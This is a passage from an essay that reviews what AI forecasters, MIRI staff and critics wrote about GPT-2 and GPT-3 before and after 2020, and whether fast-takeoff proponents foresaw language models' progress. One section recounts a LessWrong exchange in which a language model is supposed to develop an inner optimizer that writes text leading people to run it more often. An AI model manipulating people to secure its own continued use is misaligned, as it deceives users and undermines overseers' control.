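MIRI included GPT-2 in a list of links in its March 2019 newsletter, writing that the model "shows meaningful progress on a wide variety of language tasks". It quoted OpenAI's reasons for withholding the full version and linked to several discussions, including Howard's and a Verge article that also covered MIRI's disclosure policies.

The newsletter contains no forecast about AGI. Its sentence about progress is consistent with both alarm at GPT-2 and the view that the whole approach was a dead end. Most of the item is about publication, which is unsurprising because the organisation had recently decided to keep most of its own research private.

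There is no known dated public comment by Yudkowsky on GPT-2 from before GPT-3, though there may be one on social media, where he wrote a good deal and old remarks are hard to find. Neither the inner-optimizer paper that Garrabrant co-wrote nor Demski's story about a prediction machine, both published later in 2019, forecast how capable GPT-2's successors would be.

### A missing trick

A LessWrong user called orthonormal made the remark from this period that most resembles the detour reply. On 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, he wrote publicly that GPT-2 and AlphaStar "aren't really doing consequentialist reasoning". (AlphaStar was a DeepMind program that had just beaten professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II.) Defenders of the detour reply now rely on the same distinction.

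Although he thought GPT-2 lacked something important, he took its success as evidence about how close AGI was. He now expected AGI sooner, because one new trick combined with a great deal of computation might be enough. Someone who considers language models a detour should not react this way, because progress in the wrong kind of system does little to bring the right kind closer.

A defender could answer that an earlier arrival does not imply a slower takeoff, and Orthonormal's picture fits a fast one. Computing power and know-how might build up for years around programs that cannot plan, until somebody finds the missing technique and ability rises sharply. Steady improvement beforehand would then be a poor guide to what came next, which is claim 4. This argument is a natural extension of what he wrote, and it is probably the best case for saying that the detour reply existed in outline before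 GPT-3. But he did not predict years of steady improvement or tell anyone to disregard it if it came.

Unlike most later versions of the reply, his also put GPT-2 in the same group as a program trained by reward. DeepMind had first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players and then rewarded it for winning. If AlphaStar was no better than GPT-2 at consequentialist reasoning, training by reward is not enough to produce it. Someone who argues that language models are uninformative *because* they learn by imitation therefore cannot simply cite orthonormal's remark.

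In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a LessWrong post from July 2020, orthonormal recalled saying for several years that the world might be one or two breakthroughs away from AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. After comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, he went further and thought that the number might be zero, and that a later GPT might have that impact through refinement and more computing power.

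The post came two months after the GPT-3 paper, so it cannot count as an advance prediction. But it does show that one person who had drawn the crucial distinction became less sure that anything was missing as language models improved. He could have argued instead that GPT-3's progress meant little because it still wasn't doing consequentialist reasoning. He wrote under a username and for himself, so neither statement is evidence of what MIRI believed.

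### Sympathisers who saw a path

Scott Alexander took AI risk seriously and shared many readers with MIRI. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 18 February 2019, he argued that GPT-2 was doing something like what a human brain does. On this account, the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and must model the world to do this well. GPT-2 predicts words instead, but Alexander thought that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world."

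Alexander used GPT-2's flaws to support the comparison. Given an opening sentence about Legolas and Gimli, it wrote a battle scene with the right characters and a victory for good. But people vanished and the number of magic rings kept changing, as things do in dreams. A waking brain checks its predictions against the senses. A dreaming brain keeps predicting without that check, as GPT-2 does when it continues a prompt. Alexander was unsure why this should produce dream logic. One possibility he offered was that this is just what bad prediction machines sound like, in which case a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes.

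Some of his readers were more specific about what GPT-2 would need. One doubted that a network could learn to write coherently from words alone, and expected it would eventually need more direct access to the world, through images and other senses. Another, who worked in the field, expected engineers to add a component that kept track of who in a story was alive, dead or in pain. These readers had identified a real weakness in GPT-2, but GPT-3 had neither addition and wrote much more coherently because of its greater scale.

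A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still only "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander answered the next day that people are pattern matchers of this kind too (SSC Podcast, 2019, recording released on 21 February). In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, Alexander (2019) pointed to small skills that GPT-2 had picked up without instruction, such as counting from one to five and matching words to acronyms. He thought that reason might be another such skill, which AIs did not yet have but could learn.

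Alexander then imagined a far stronger predictor with nearly unlimited text and computing power. Its training data would contain many proofs, and the simplest way to predict the next step of any proof would be to model mathematics itself, or the minds of mathematicians. Someone could type in "P != NP", a famous open problem about the limits of computation, and the machine would predict one step after another until it had a proof. He thought this would show that intelligence is pattern matching done extremely well, because the machine would still be matching patterns.

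This is an argument against claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI. It resembles Arbital's argument that a machine imitating human planners must represent planning internally, so a fast-takeoff proponent who accepted one had some reason to accept the other. But "near-infinite" data is a large assumption. A critic can agree that an unlimited predictor would find the proof but think that real ones will run out of text or money long before that. Alexander was arguing about what prediction is, and he did not say how quickly predictors would improve or what would happen to the economy as they did.

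Branwen (2019), in *February 2019 News*, noted that the raw computation for GPT-2 had cost only about $43,000 and that OpenAI had not trained it to the limit. He wrote that OpenAI could afford to scale it up a hundredfold. At the same price per unit of computation, that would cost $4.3 million, which he said was still less than the cost of OpenAI Five, its program for playing the video game Dota 2. He asked, "If GPT-2 is this good now, what does it look like scaled further", and perhaps with a few improvements to its design.

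GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is close to Branwen's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because his figure was for computation, but no one else discussed here came as close to describing what OpenAI did next. He posed the idea as a question and didn't name any particular ability the larger model would have. He also edits his old pages, so his wording is harder to date than a forum post. Even so, the calculation was simple enough for anyone to do in February 2019, and it gave proponents a concrete proposal to respond to if they believed that a GPT-2 100 times larger would be irrelevant to AGI.

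### Gurkenglas and the doubters

The boldest claims came from a LessWrong user called Gurkenglas. Gurkenglas (2019), in *Implications of GPT-2*, would not have been surprised if a future version of the model could change the world's prospects, using methods that people had already designed. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge questions a machine or a person, are the sort of thing one finds on the Internet.
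2. A good enough language model could therefore continue such a transcript, with a human judge writing the other half.
3. To predict what a speaker says next, it helps to know how intelligent the speaker is. A weak model asked to continue an intelligent speaker will produce buzzwords, and a strong one will say something intelligent.
4. Generating text takes much less computation than training the model, so its owners could run many simulated experts together, as in Christiano's proposals for teams of imitators.
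5. The simulated experts could be AI safety researchers, and they could work on making AI safe.

Gurkenglas called this "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", meaning machines that choose every action to maximize some score. This view contradicts claims 1 and 2 taken together, since the language model would itself be the source of the superintelligence. It is also an early example of someone seeing a language model's lack of agency as an advantage, rather than as a reason to expect AGI to come from elsewhere, as in the detour reply.

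One doubter replied that they were "pretty sure" GPT-2 could not even continue a sentence that began to sort the list [3,1,2,2]. The doubter then worried that GPT-2 might succeed by luck, because small numbers tend to appear in order in ordinary text, so they proposed repeatedly asking it for the median of five small random numbers instead, such as 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8. They predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least a fifth of the time.

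Gurkenglas thought that whether GPT-2 passed the doubter's test might depend on how one read its output. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program then draws one at random. If GPT-2 gave the correct median a probability of 60%, it would answer wrongly in 40% of the draws, but a user who always took any answer with a probability above 50% would get the right one every time. Nobody in the exchange reported running the test.

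Another participant later accused the doubter of moving the goalposts, citing DeepMind's work on transformers that solved written mathematics problems and then GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic without special training. The doubter could not see how the goalposts had moved. The two had read an exception in the original claim differently. It excluded cases where the training data contained "the exact same problem but with different labels". The critic took this to cover sums with different numbers, which made the claim seem harder to test than it was. The doubter had meant only a change of names, such as *Y* in place of *X*.

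This doubter had named a task and given an example and even a failure rate, but two people still disagreed about what would count against the claim. Statements such as "AGI will need a different kind of system" leave far more room for that kind of disagreement.

The two also argued about whether a language model might develop a goal. The doubter imagined a highly capable network whose only goal was to make its current prediction perfect. Because the network couldn't tell one use of itself from another, it might write something that led people to run it many more times in situations where its predictions were bound to succeed. Gurkenglas objected that training rewards only accuracy on the next word and that people add the conversation afterwards, so the model would have no reason to seek further runs unless it contained an inner optimizer. After more thought, the doubter agreed that an inner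 optimizer better described the worry.

By the end, both sides accepted that the danger was an inner optimizer, and both were discussing GPT-2 and its descendants. Until then, the hidden-agent argument had mostly been about hypothetical imitators. Here two people familiar with MIRI's ideas applied it to a real series of language models, and neither suggested that it was a mistake to worry about such models.

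### Sceptical readings

In 2017, MIRI had relayed Sarah Constantin's doubts about deep learning's progress in language. By 2019, she thought GPT-2 was "disturbingly good". In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) wrote that OpenAI's samples seemed perfectly normal when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. In one, a newly discovered unicorn had four horns. In another, a morning mist cleared and "the day turned to dusk". A third gave the volume of a human brain as one and a half cubic centimetres.

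Constantin concluded that OpenAI had built something that could pass a Turing test against people on autopilot. She drew on an essay in which Hanson argued that students and television pundits often get by on knowing which words go together. She thought that machine learning could handle effortless pattern recognition, but that explicit reasoning was "generally beyond ML's current capabilities".

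A defender of the detour reply could use Constantin's distinction. If language models reproduce only what people do without concentrating, their progress shows how much of human talk is easy, and the hard part remains to be done. But Constantin was describing "current" machine learning in 2019, and she did not predict that larger models would keep failing. When the newsletter Last Week in AI republished her essay that September, its introduction added that the essay held equally for the larger versions of GPT-2 released since, which is also a statement about existing models.

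One of her readers went further. He or she divided intelligence into perception, action and reasoning, placed GPT-2 at the first level, and doubted that statistical methods would achieve the other two in practice. The reader thought AGI might arrive in 75 years if scaling turned out to be enough. If not, it would take longer, and researchers might do better to return to methods based on logic. This is a fairly clear statement of claims 1 and 2 from someone who expected AGI to be very far away, so it shows that people could doubt language models without believing in a fast takeoff.

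The LessWrong post *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, probably from early 2020, drew a response that matched the later reply even more closely. The post argued carefully that GPT-2 had a kind of understanding. When asked ten times what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones, GPT-2 mostly answered that the word had to do with cutting off or killing, but it mentioned a head only once. The post also cited research in which GPT-2 did worse than chance at telling sensible sentences from their opposites, such as statements about whether people need their air conditioner on a hot day. GPT-2 had learned which ideas belong together but had not reliably learned how they are related.

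A sceptic in the comments wrote of GPT-2, "Without further architecturally different additions it is just a remixing engine," and said that any intelligence it showed reflected the people whose writing it was trained on. The sceptic added that it could not form plans, work towards long-term goals "or really operate as an agent at all". Another participant was willing to wait and see, and said that a machine that behaved like a person with an IQ above 120 would count as intelligent enough, whatever was inside it.

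The sceptic's complaint contains much of the detour reply, including the need for a different design, the absence of agency and the idea that imitation only gives back what people put in. It lacks the part about takeoff, and the sceptic allows that AGI might be a language model with additions, which is a looser version of claim 2 than defenders usually need. But it shows that these ideas were in circulation before GPT-3 and could be stated in a few sentences. A fast-takeoff proponent who already held this view could have put it on record without a new theory.

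Participants in another LessWrong discussion, *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, considered what would happen if someone gave a superhuman language model the words "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is..." and let it continue. Someone objected that even a much more powerful GPT-2 would write the sort of thing an average Internet user would think of. One of Byrnes's readers made the same point about Alzheimer's disease that August. In response, Gurkenglas proposed choosing a prompt that would make a brilliant reply the likely one.

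None of these people stated claim 4, that gradual progress in language models would say nothing about takeoff speed:

| Who | Date | Words used | Bearing on claims 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 February 2019 | "we can expect performance to increase further" | Mild support for 3 |
| orthonormal | 15 February 2019 | "aren't really doing consequentialist reasoning" | Loose support for 2; compatible with 4 |
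| Alexander | 18–19 February 2019 | "AIs don't have them yet. But they can learn." | Against 1 |
| Branwen | February 2019 | "what does it look like scaled further" | Points towards 3, as a question |
| MIRI | March 2019 | "meaningful progress" | None |
| Gurkenglas | 2019 | "a source of superintelligence" | Against 1 and 2 |
| Gurkenglas's doubter | 2019 | "simple formal problems" that GPT-2 would fail | None; concerns GPT-2 only |
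| Constantin | 2019 | "generally beyond ML's current capabilities" | None; describes the present |
| Sceptic replying to *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* | Probably early 2020 | "just a remixing engine" | Supports 1, and 2 loosely |
| orthonormal | July 2020, after GPT-3 | Perhaps no more breakthroughs needed (paraphrase) | Against 1 and 2 |

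## What other forecasters expected of language models

By 2020, the idea that a good enough text predictor would be intelligent was at least twenty years old. It did not come from either side of the foom debate, and its supporters had used equations to set it out in writing.

### Compressing Wikipedia

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, whose theory of reward-seeking agents MIRI later drew on in its first agenda, funded a prize for compressing an excerpt of Wikipedia. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explained what file sizes had to do with AI:

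1. If a model gives a string *s* the probability P(*s*), the best code for *s* takes log₂(1/P(*s*)) bits. A string with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten bits. Computers can turn any such model into a compressor, so the hard part is making the predictions.
2. People have a model of this kind in their heads. They know that someone is more likely to say "recognize speech" than "reckon eyes peach", though the two sound nearly the same.
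3. A machine with the same model could answer a question *q* by giving each possible answer *a* the probability P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*)/P(*q*).
4. Its answers would vary just as a person's do, so a judge could not tell the two apart and the machine would pass the Turing test.

Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* had similarly argued in 1999 that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are". Chatbots now produce answers much as the third step describes.

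Mahoney's public argument opposes claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI, and is specifically about text, but it is tentative as a forecast. When he asked whether the benchmark would lead to AI, he answered, "That is not known." He also called it an open question whether a machine could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He was inclined to think it could, because a blind person can learn from other people that the sky is blue. He thought that entering knowledge by hand had always failed, and gave Cyc as an example two years before Hanson defended Cyc against Yudkowsky.

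Mahoney was right that programs should use more memory and processing power as hardware got cheaper, but wrong to want their text limited to one gigabyte, roughly what a person reads and hears in a lifetime. He thought that with more text, programs could simply count phrases and would learn less about grammar and meaning. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text.

Someone could accept Mahoney's reasoning without expecting anything like GPT-3. Branwen had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, since the rare and subtle things a model would have to learn might take more text than exists. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what a network learns as its predictions improve. An untrained network needs 8 bits for each character. This falls to about 5 once it learns which letters are common, and to 3 or 4 once it learns words. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense.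 People need about 0.7. Near the end, large gains in understanding hardly change the score. A model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses.

The prize gives some reason for that doubt. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* presents better compressors as "a path to AGI" and lists the current record for a billion characters as about 110 megabytes. That is 0.88 bits per character, less than the 1 bit that Mahoney estimated for ordinary English. Wikipedia's repetitive markup makes the text easier to compress, but the winning programs still cannot hold a conversation. The rules also count the size of the program, to stop anyone from hiding the text inside it. Gwern Branwen's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out that this excludes the scale at which modern AI improves. GPT-3's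 parameters fill hundreds of gigabytes, so it could never win a contest to compress a one-gigabyte file.

Hutter's supporters were still making their case just before GPT-3. Bowery (February 2020) announced a €500,000 purse in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* and called the contest an advance on the Turing test because it rewards each small improvement. Anyone who followed AI could have come across the idea, and Hutter's work was well known at MIRI. But in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had started from much the same mathematics and stressed what prediction leaves out.

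### Legg's dates

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted when AGI would arrive more than ten years before GPT-3. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg's 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. Legg added that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, though this is his own recollection.

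Legg also guessed that within ten years researchers would have generative models powerful enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A generative model learns to produce data like the data it was trained on, as GPT-2 does with text, so Legg expected something related to a language model to be a central part of AGI. But in the post he discussed these models in connection with the brain, not text, and the methods he named, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, had little to do with GPT-3.

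At the end of 2011, Legg predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it had not seen before. At the end of 2019, GPT-2 had the language ability but none of the others. Legg had expected language to be one modest skill among several, but it came first and advanced much further than the rest. He was much closer than most people on timing and on the importance of learning, but he did not predict claim 3, that language models would become widely capable, step by step, before AGI.

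### The case for existing methods

In a 2016 essay on "prosaic" AGI, Christiano argued that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He suggested that a large neural network might match the quick, intuitive part of human thought, and that engineers could add simple mechanisms such as memory and train the whole system with some mixture of rewards and imitation. This leans against claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system. But Christiano presented this as a possibility worth preparing for, and MIRI had announced a research programme on nearly the same possibility in May of that year. The two documents are closer than the later dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky suggests.

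*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, posted on LessWrong in 2015, had made a bolder version of this argument. It described simple architectures combined with general-purpose learning as a path to AGI, "and perhaps the only viable path". Its evidence included one such system that had learned to play Atari games. Like Christiano's essay, it supported learning in general and did not single out text.

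The people who did act on text were at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever were among the authors of the GPT-2 paper, and OpenAI's announcement had said that more data and computation should improve the results. In January 2020 a group there that included Amodei published measurements of how a language model's prediction error falls as its makers enlarge it. With the constants that Branwen uses for GPT-3, the relation is

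*L* ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

where *L* is the error and *C* is the computation, in units of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of about 1.73, and it kept to the trend.

This was the closest thing to a proper forecast about scaling before May 2020. It was public and numerical, and it would have been wrong if larger models had stopped improving early, as Branwen had expected them to. But the formula forecast only a model's error, so nobody could have used it to work out that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples. Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

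There is less evidence of what Amodei and Sutskever expected. Branwen quotes Sutskever as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things," which no plausible result would have contradicted. Amodei had published little. Branwen has noted that Amodei's idea of a "big blob of compute" held up well, but that in 2013 he seemed to expect neural networks to have no particular goals and to be easy to confine to answering questions. If either man also wrote accurate forecasts in private, they can't count in anyone's favour, and neither can MIRI's unpublished memos.

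OpenAI's spending is better evidence than these remarks. It created a for-profit company that could raise money for larger models, while DeepMind and Google Brain, which had more computers and staff, did not build a GPT-3. Branwen's explanation is that DeepMind expected to assemble AGI from many separately invented parts, each of which could then be scaled, while OpenAI was betting on scale itself. OpenAI also had more reason to gamble because it had less money, so we can't infer from the bet how likely it thought success was.

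### Hanson's babblers

In *Better Babblers* (2017), the essay that Constantin later drew on, Hanson considered what machines would do with large amounts of text. He wrote that a writer can choose a second word that fits the first, then a third that fits those two, and so on to higher "orders" of correlation. Simple statistics are enough for the lowest orders, he thought, and machine learning can reach somewhat higher ones with enough data, which he had heard was about ten million examples per category. He called talk that relies mostly on low orders "babbling", and thought it covered small talk, most inspirational lectures and what the median student writes in an exam.

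Hanson predicted that machines would "slowly get better at babbling". They would imitate poor student essays, so schools would have to work harder to catch cheats. People would start to avoid styles of conversation that machines could copy, perhaps by making more sense, but perhaps only by being more ironic or personal. He expected this kind of learning to be enough for many games and some translation, but far from enough in the many fields where people rely on deep structures of concepts.

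Hanson's prediction about essays was specific and came true. No fast-takeoff proponent is known to have written anything before 2019 that was as definite about programs that learn from text. Hanson, the leading critic of foom, also had the order of events roughly right. He expected machines to talk fluently long before they could think as people do, which is a weak form of claim 3.

Hanson underestimated how far text prediction would go. GPT-3 could do some arithmetic and write JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked, and neither is babbling in his sense. Branwen's account of training may explain why GPT-3 could do this. On that account, a network that has learned the easy correlations can improve further only by learning what produces them. Hanson did not consider that predicting words might itself push a machine to learn deep structure. His view of text predictors is fairly close to the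 one behind the detour reply, in which the machine picks up the surface of what people know.

GPT-2 does not seem to have changed Hanson's view of how far away AGI was. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones, in which people also pointed to impressive demonstrations, and he gave AlphaGo as an example. He still expected intelligence to need a great many separate tools. He was right about the importance of large industries and human data, which Yudkowsky had underestimated, but he underestimated how much one simple tool could do with them.

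### The researchers' dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people at various tasks. The median answers were 2024 for translating, 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061.

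By these answers, the typical researcher expected machines to write competent essays 35 years before AGI. A year later, Yudkowsky joked in his fire alarm essay that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. The survey was more accurate than the joke about the order of events. Its date for essays was somewhat late, since language models could write them well by 2023. The questions also covered each task separately, so a respondent could have pictured one program for translation and another for essays, without expecting a single text predictor to do both.

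The answers were also not very stable. Hanson pointed out in his interview that researchers gave much later dates when asked about job losses than when asked about what machines could do, though the two should nearly coincide. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander admired the 352 experts' answers from 2016 but thought much less of the second survey, in 2022.

Individual researchers have admitted that they did not foresee how language models would progress. In August 2020, Irpan (2020) recalled in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that in 2015 he had given AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. He had expected the need to label data by hand to hold the field back. GPT-3 needed no such labels, and learning without them had improved "way faster than I expected". He moved his 10% date ten years earlier and his 50% date five years earlier. He had heard the Hutter Prize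 argument, and a professor of language processing had told him that full language understanding would amount to human-level AI, but he said that such opinions were nowhere near universal in the field. Irpan was writing after the event, though he had less reason to invent a failed forecast than a successful one.

### Credit after the fact

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen wrote that nobody had foreseen the rise of deep learning except "a few diehard connectionists", naming Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. By 2023 he thought that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things, because half of his confidence came from neuroscience discoveries that researchers have mostly abandoned. Branwen thought that Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1998 that hardware to match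 a human brain would be affordable in the 2020s, had paid too little attention to training. Branwen included himself among those who were wrong, along with nearly everyone on LessWrong at the time who had looked at neural networks.

In 2021, after claiming to have come out of the foom debate better than Hanson, Yudkowsky named other people who had made bold and correct predictions. He credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could master Go. He credited Amodei with predicting that adding more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 "instead of just asymptoting and petering out". Amodei's is the forecast about language models that would help the defenders most, but he was outside their camp.

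One critic objected that none of this was a real track record, writing, "Log score or it didn't happen." A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it requires a probability stated in advance. Another reader complained that the critic had readily accepted Ben Garfinkel's equally informal case against Yudkowsky. The complaint is fair, and requiring log scores would also rule out most of the praise for Amodei and for Hanson's essay. Legg gave probabilities for AGI, but neither he nor anyone else discussed here published a probability that text predictors would become widely capable before AGI.

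Fast-takeoff proponents did slightly worse than their critics on language models, by the looser standard of what people wrote down. Hanson and the surveyed researchers expected machines to write passable prose long before AGI, while Yudkowsky's few remarks suggest he did not. The gap is small, because Hanson thought such machines would only babble, and Christiano's case for existing methods went little further than MIRI's own plans. Both camps did much worse than the group at OpenAI that built GPT-3.

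## What proponents later said they had believed

Since GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, several fast-takeoff proponents have described what they used to expect from language models. These accounts can't count as advance predictions, but they are evidence of what the proponents once believed. People who know how things turned out tend to remember having half expected it, so a flattering recollection should be backed by a document from before the event. Yudkowsky remembers anticipating something like GPT-3 in his debate with Hanson, but no such document supports this. Much of the testimony about language is embarrassing to the people who gave it, and it needs less support because hindsight usually makes people remember their past views as more accurate than they were.

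### Ngo's question

In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about AGI in a text chat that Soares moderated. Ngo began by asking how strongly GPT-3 favoured Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But GPT-3 did not convince him that the same design, scaled to 300 trillion parameters (about 1,700 times as many), would match a human.

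Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky replied, "not especially that come to mind?" He added that, on his model of the future, he was not supposed to know this "unless there is a rare flash of predictability".

If Yudkowsky remembered forecasting that language models would become widely capable before AGI (claim 3), he had good reason to say so, because it would have answered the question well. He was replying quickly in a live chat, and his reply doesn't cover 2016 to 2020, when he wrote about AlphaGo and machines that imitate people. But his known writing from those years contains no such forecast either.

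The reply is also consistent with his 2017 fire alarm essay, in which he called it "laughably hard" to predict what AI would be unable to do in ten years. If he really had no view about how AGI would be built, language models are not evidence that he was right, and he cannot say that events went as he had described.

However, two of Yudkowsky's later remarks in the chat imply that his model had led him to expect less from GPT-3 than it achieved, even if he had never written that expectation down. While discussing with Ngo whether a machine without general intelligence could do science, he said that GPT-3 had been real evidence of "AI capabilities advancing faster than I expected". He also thought it was evidence that GPT-3's task needed shallower thinking than he had supposed.

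He still had expectations about the order of events, and thought it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AGIs that could hold humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run their own companies, but were not much good at science. This was a milder version of his 2017 joke, which treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as already an AGI. By 2021 a machine could converse without being an AGI, and he doubted only that there would be a long gap between much stronger conversational machines and machines that were competent at science.

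Ngo suggested a harder case, in which GPT's remixed sentences slowly became more coherent until a later version could debate a professor of economics as an equal. Yudkowsky said that the model could do this without being able to do science if it had read its arguments on the Internet. Ngo pointed out that this position made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. The position may be correct, but Yudkowsky stated it eighteen months after GPT-3. If he had written in 2015 that a program might debate economics with a professor and still be unable to do science, he would have come close to making claim 3.

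Yudkowsky made forecasts about language models in this conversation. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and thought the same was largely true of a GPT-5 with GPT-3's design but more layers and more training. Asked about business, he expected companies to earn large profits by adding one machine skill to work that people mostly did, with little effect on world output before AGI. He was willing to be specific when pressed, but nobody pressed him about text in 2015.

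Ngo also recalled that when he visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, Christiano was optimistic about language, though Ngo did not know how far OpenAI had got with GPT-2 by then. This recollection favors the gradualist side and concerns a private conversation at the lab that was building the model. It deserves no more credit than a similar story about MIRI would.

### Language before science

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made the most explicit admission. In 2023 he wrote that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict AI would achieve GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels" of language ability so early, for example "before it can match humans in general science ability". He called this an update to some of their models of AI.

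That example makes the admission about the order of events as well as their dates, because a system that cannot match people at science is not an AGI. Claim 3 is that language models will become widely capable before AGI exists, so Bensinger was saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had made the main prediction that the detour reply depends on.

Bensinger's sentence does not show that the two men expected the opposite, because a person who did not predict an event may still have thought it fairly likely. He was also speaking partly for someone else, although Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo matches what he said. The concession was useful to him because he was rejecting a larger accusation, that MIRI's case for AI risk had depended on machines being bad at language, and a defence usually sounds more reasonable when it concedes a small point. Still, he could have rejected the accusation without mentioning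 forecasts.

The accusation came up again later that year, when Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment look easier than MIRI had said. MIRI called this part value identification, the problem of getting a function that measures how good or bad any outcome is. MIRI had often illustrated it with machines that take instructions too literally. Yudkowsky had imagined a device that, when told to get someone's mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, however, generally does what a user means and gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome would be good.

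In a footnote, Barnett suspected that MIRI's staff had expected machines to understand ordinary language "just barely before AGI", too late for anyone to make use of it. This guess is the only part of his argument that bears on language forecasts. It would explain why they had not planned to solve value identification by asking a machine that could talk, since someone who expected years of such machines before AGI would at least have considered the idea. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that an AGI would fail to understand people.

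The explanation is plausible, but MIRI's record does not entirely fit it. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered training a machine to answer questions as a trusted person would, so they were already familiar with the idea.

For support, Barnett quoted Bensinger's admission and a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and promised to try to remember the line.

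Taken at face value, the line nearly rules out claim 3. If understanding one sentence is nearly as hard as taking over the world, then a machine that understands English is very close to superintelligence, and such machines can't spend a long period answering customers' questions and drafting letters. Yudkowsky publicly approved of the line ten years before GPT-3. His approval is better evidence than any memory from 2023, and it supports the same conclusion as the 2017 joke.

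Yudkowsky's reply also compliments someone else's slogan. A defender can argue that "understanding" in 2010 meant something deeper than GPT-3's skill with words, so language models do not contradict the slogan. But on that reading, the slogan did not forecast anything about machines that write fluently without understanding. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore either some evidence against claim 3 or irrelevant to such machines.

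Bensinger answered the broader charge by returning to the story of the burning building. He wrote that the story does assume a device that is bad at language, but the argument does not rest on that assumption. Even if the device were excellent at conversation, its makers would still have to get the right content into its goals. In another reply on MIRI's behalf, the writer said that if anyone had asked in those years whether a superintelligence would be very good at predicting human text, the answer would certainly have been yes. The writer wished that somebody had archived the old conversations so that people could search them for the difference between what a machine can predict and what it prefers.

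These replies reasonably defend MIRI's views on alignment, and the 2014 agenda supports them. But they do not support claim 3. A superintelligence that predicts text well would arrive with or after AGI, whereas GPT-3 came before AGI. Even if someone at MIRI said in an old conversation that a superintelligence could imitate human writing, that would not show that anyone there expected a much weaker machine to do it.

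Barnett also quoted Soares conceding that one possible support for an older argument would not hold in every case. This was the idea that humanity would be "completely foreign" to an AI, for instance because the AI was a mathematically simple seed that had grown with little exposure to people. The AI that Yudkowsky described at Jane Street in 2011, which gains understanding before it reads the Internet, is recognisably of that kind. Defenders can use this as evidence that proponents had another sort of machine in mind, which is roughly claim 2. But people who imagined an AI growing up with little exposure to humans were probably not imagining one made from human writing.

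### Stacking more layers

Yudkowsky has said that he once held something like claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him. About eleven minutes in, Yudkowsky recalled that "back in the day" he had gone around saying that he did not think "just stacking more layers of transformers" would lead all the way to AGI. He added that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and that people should notice and admit such mistakes. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

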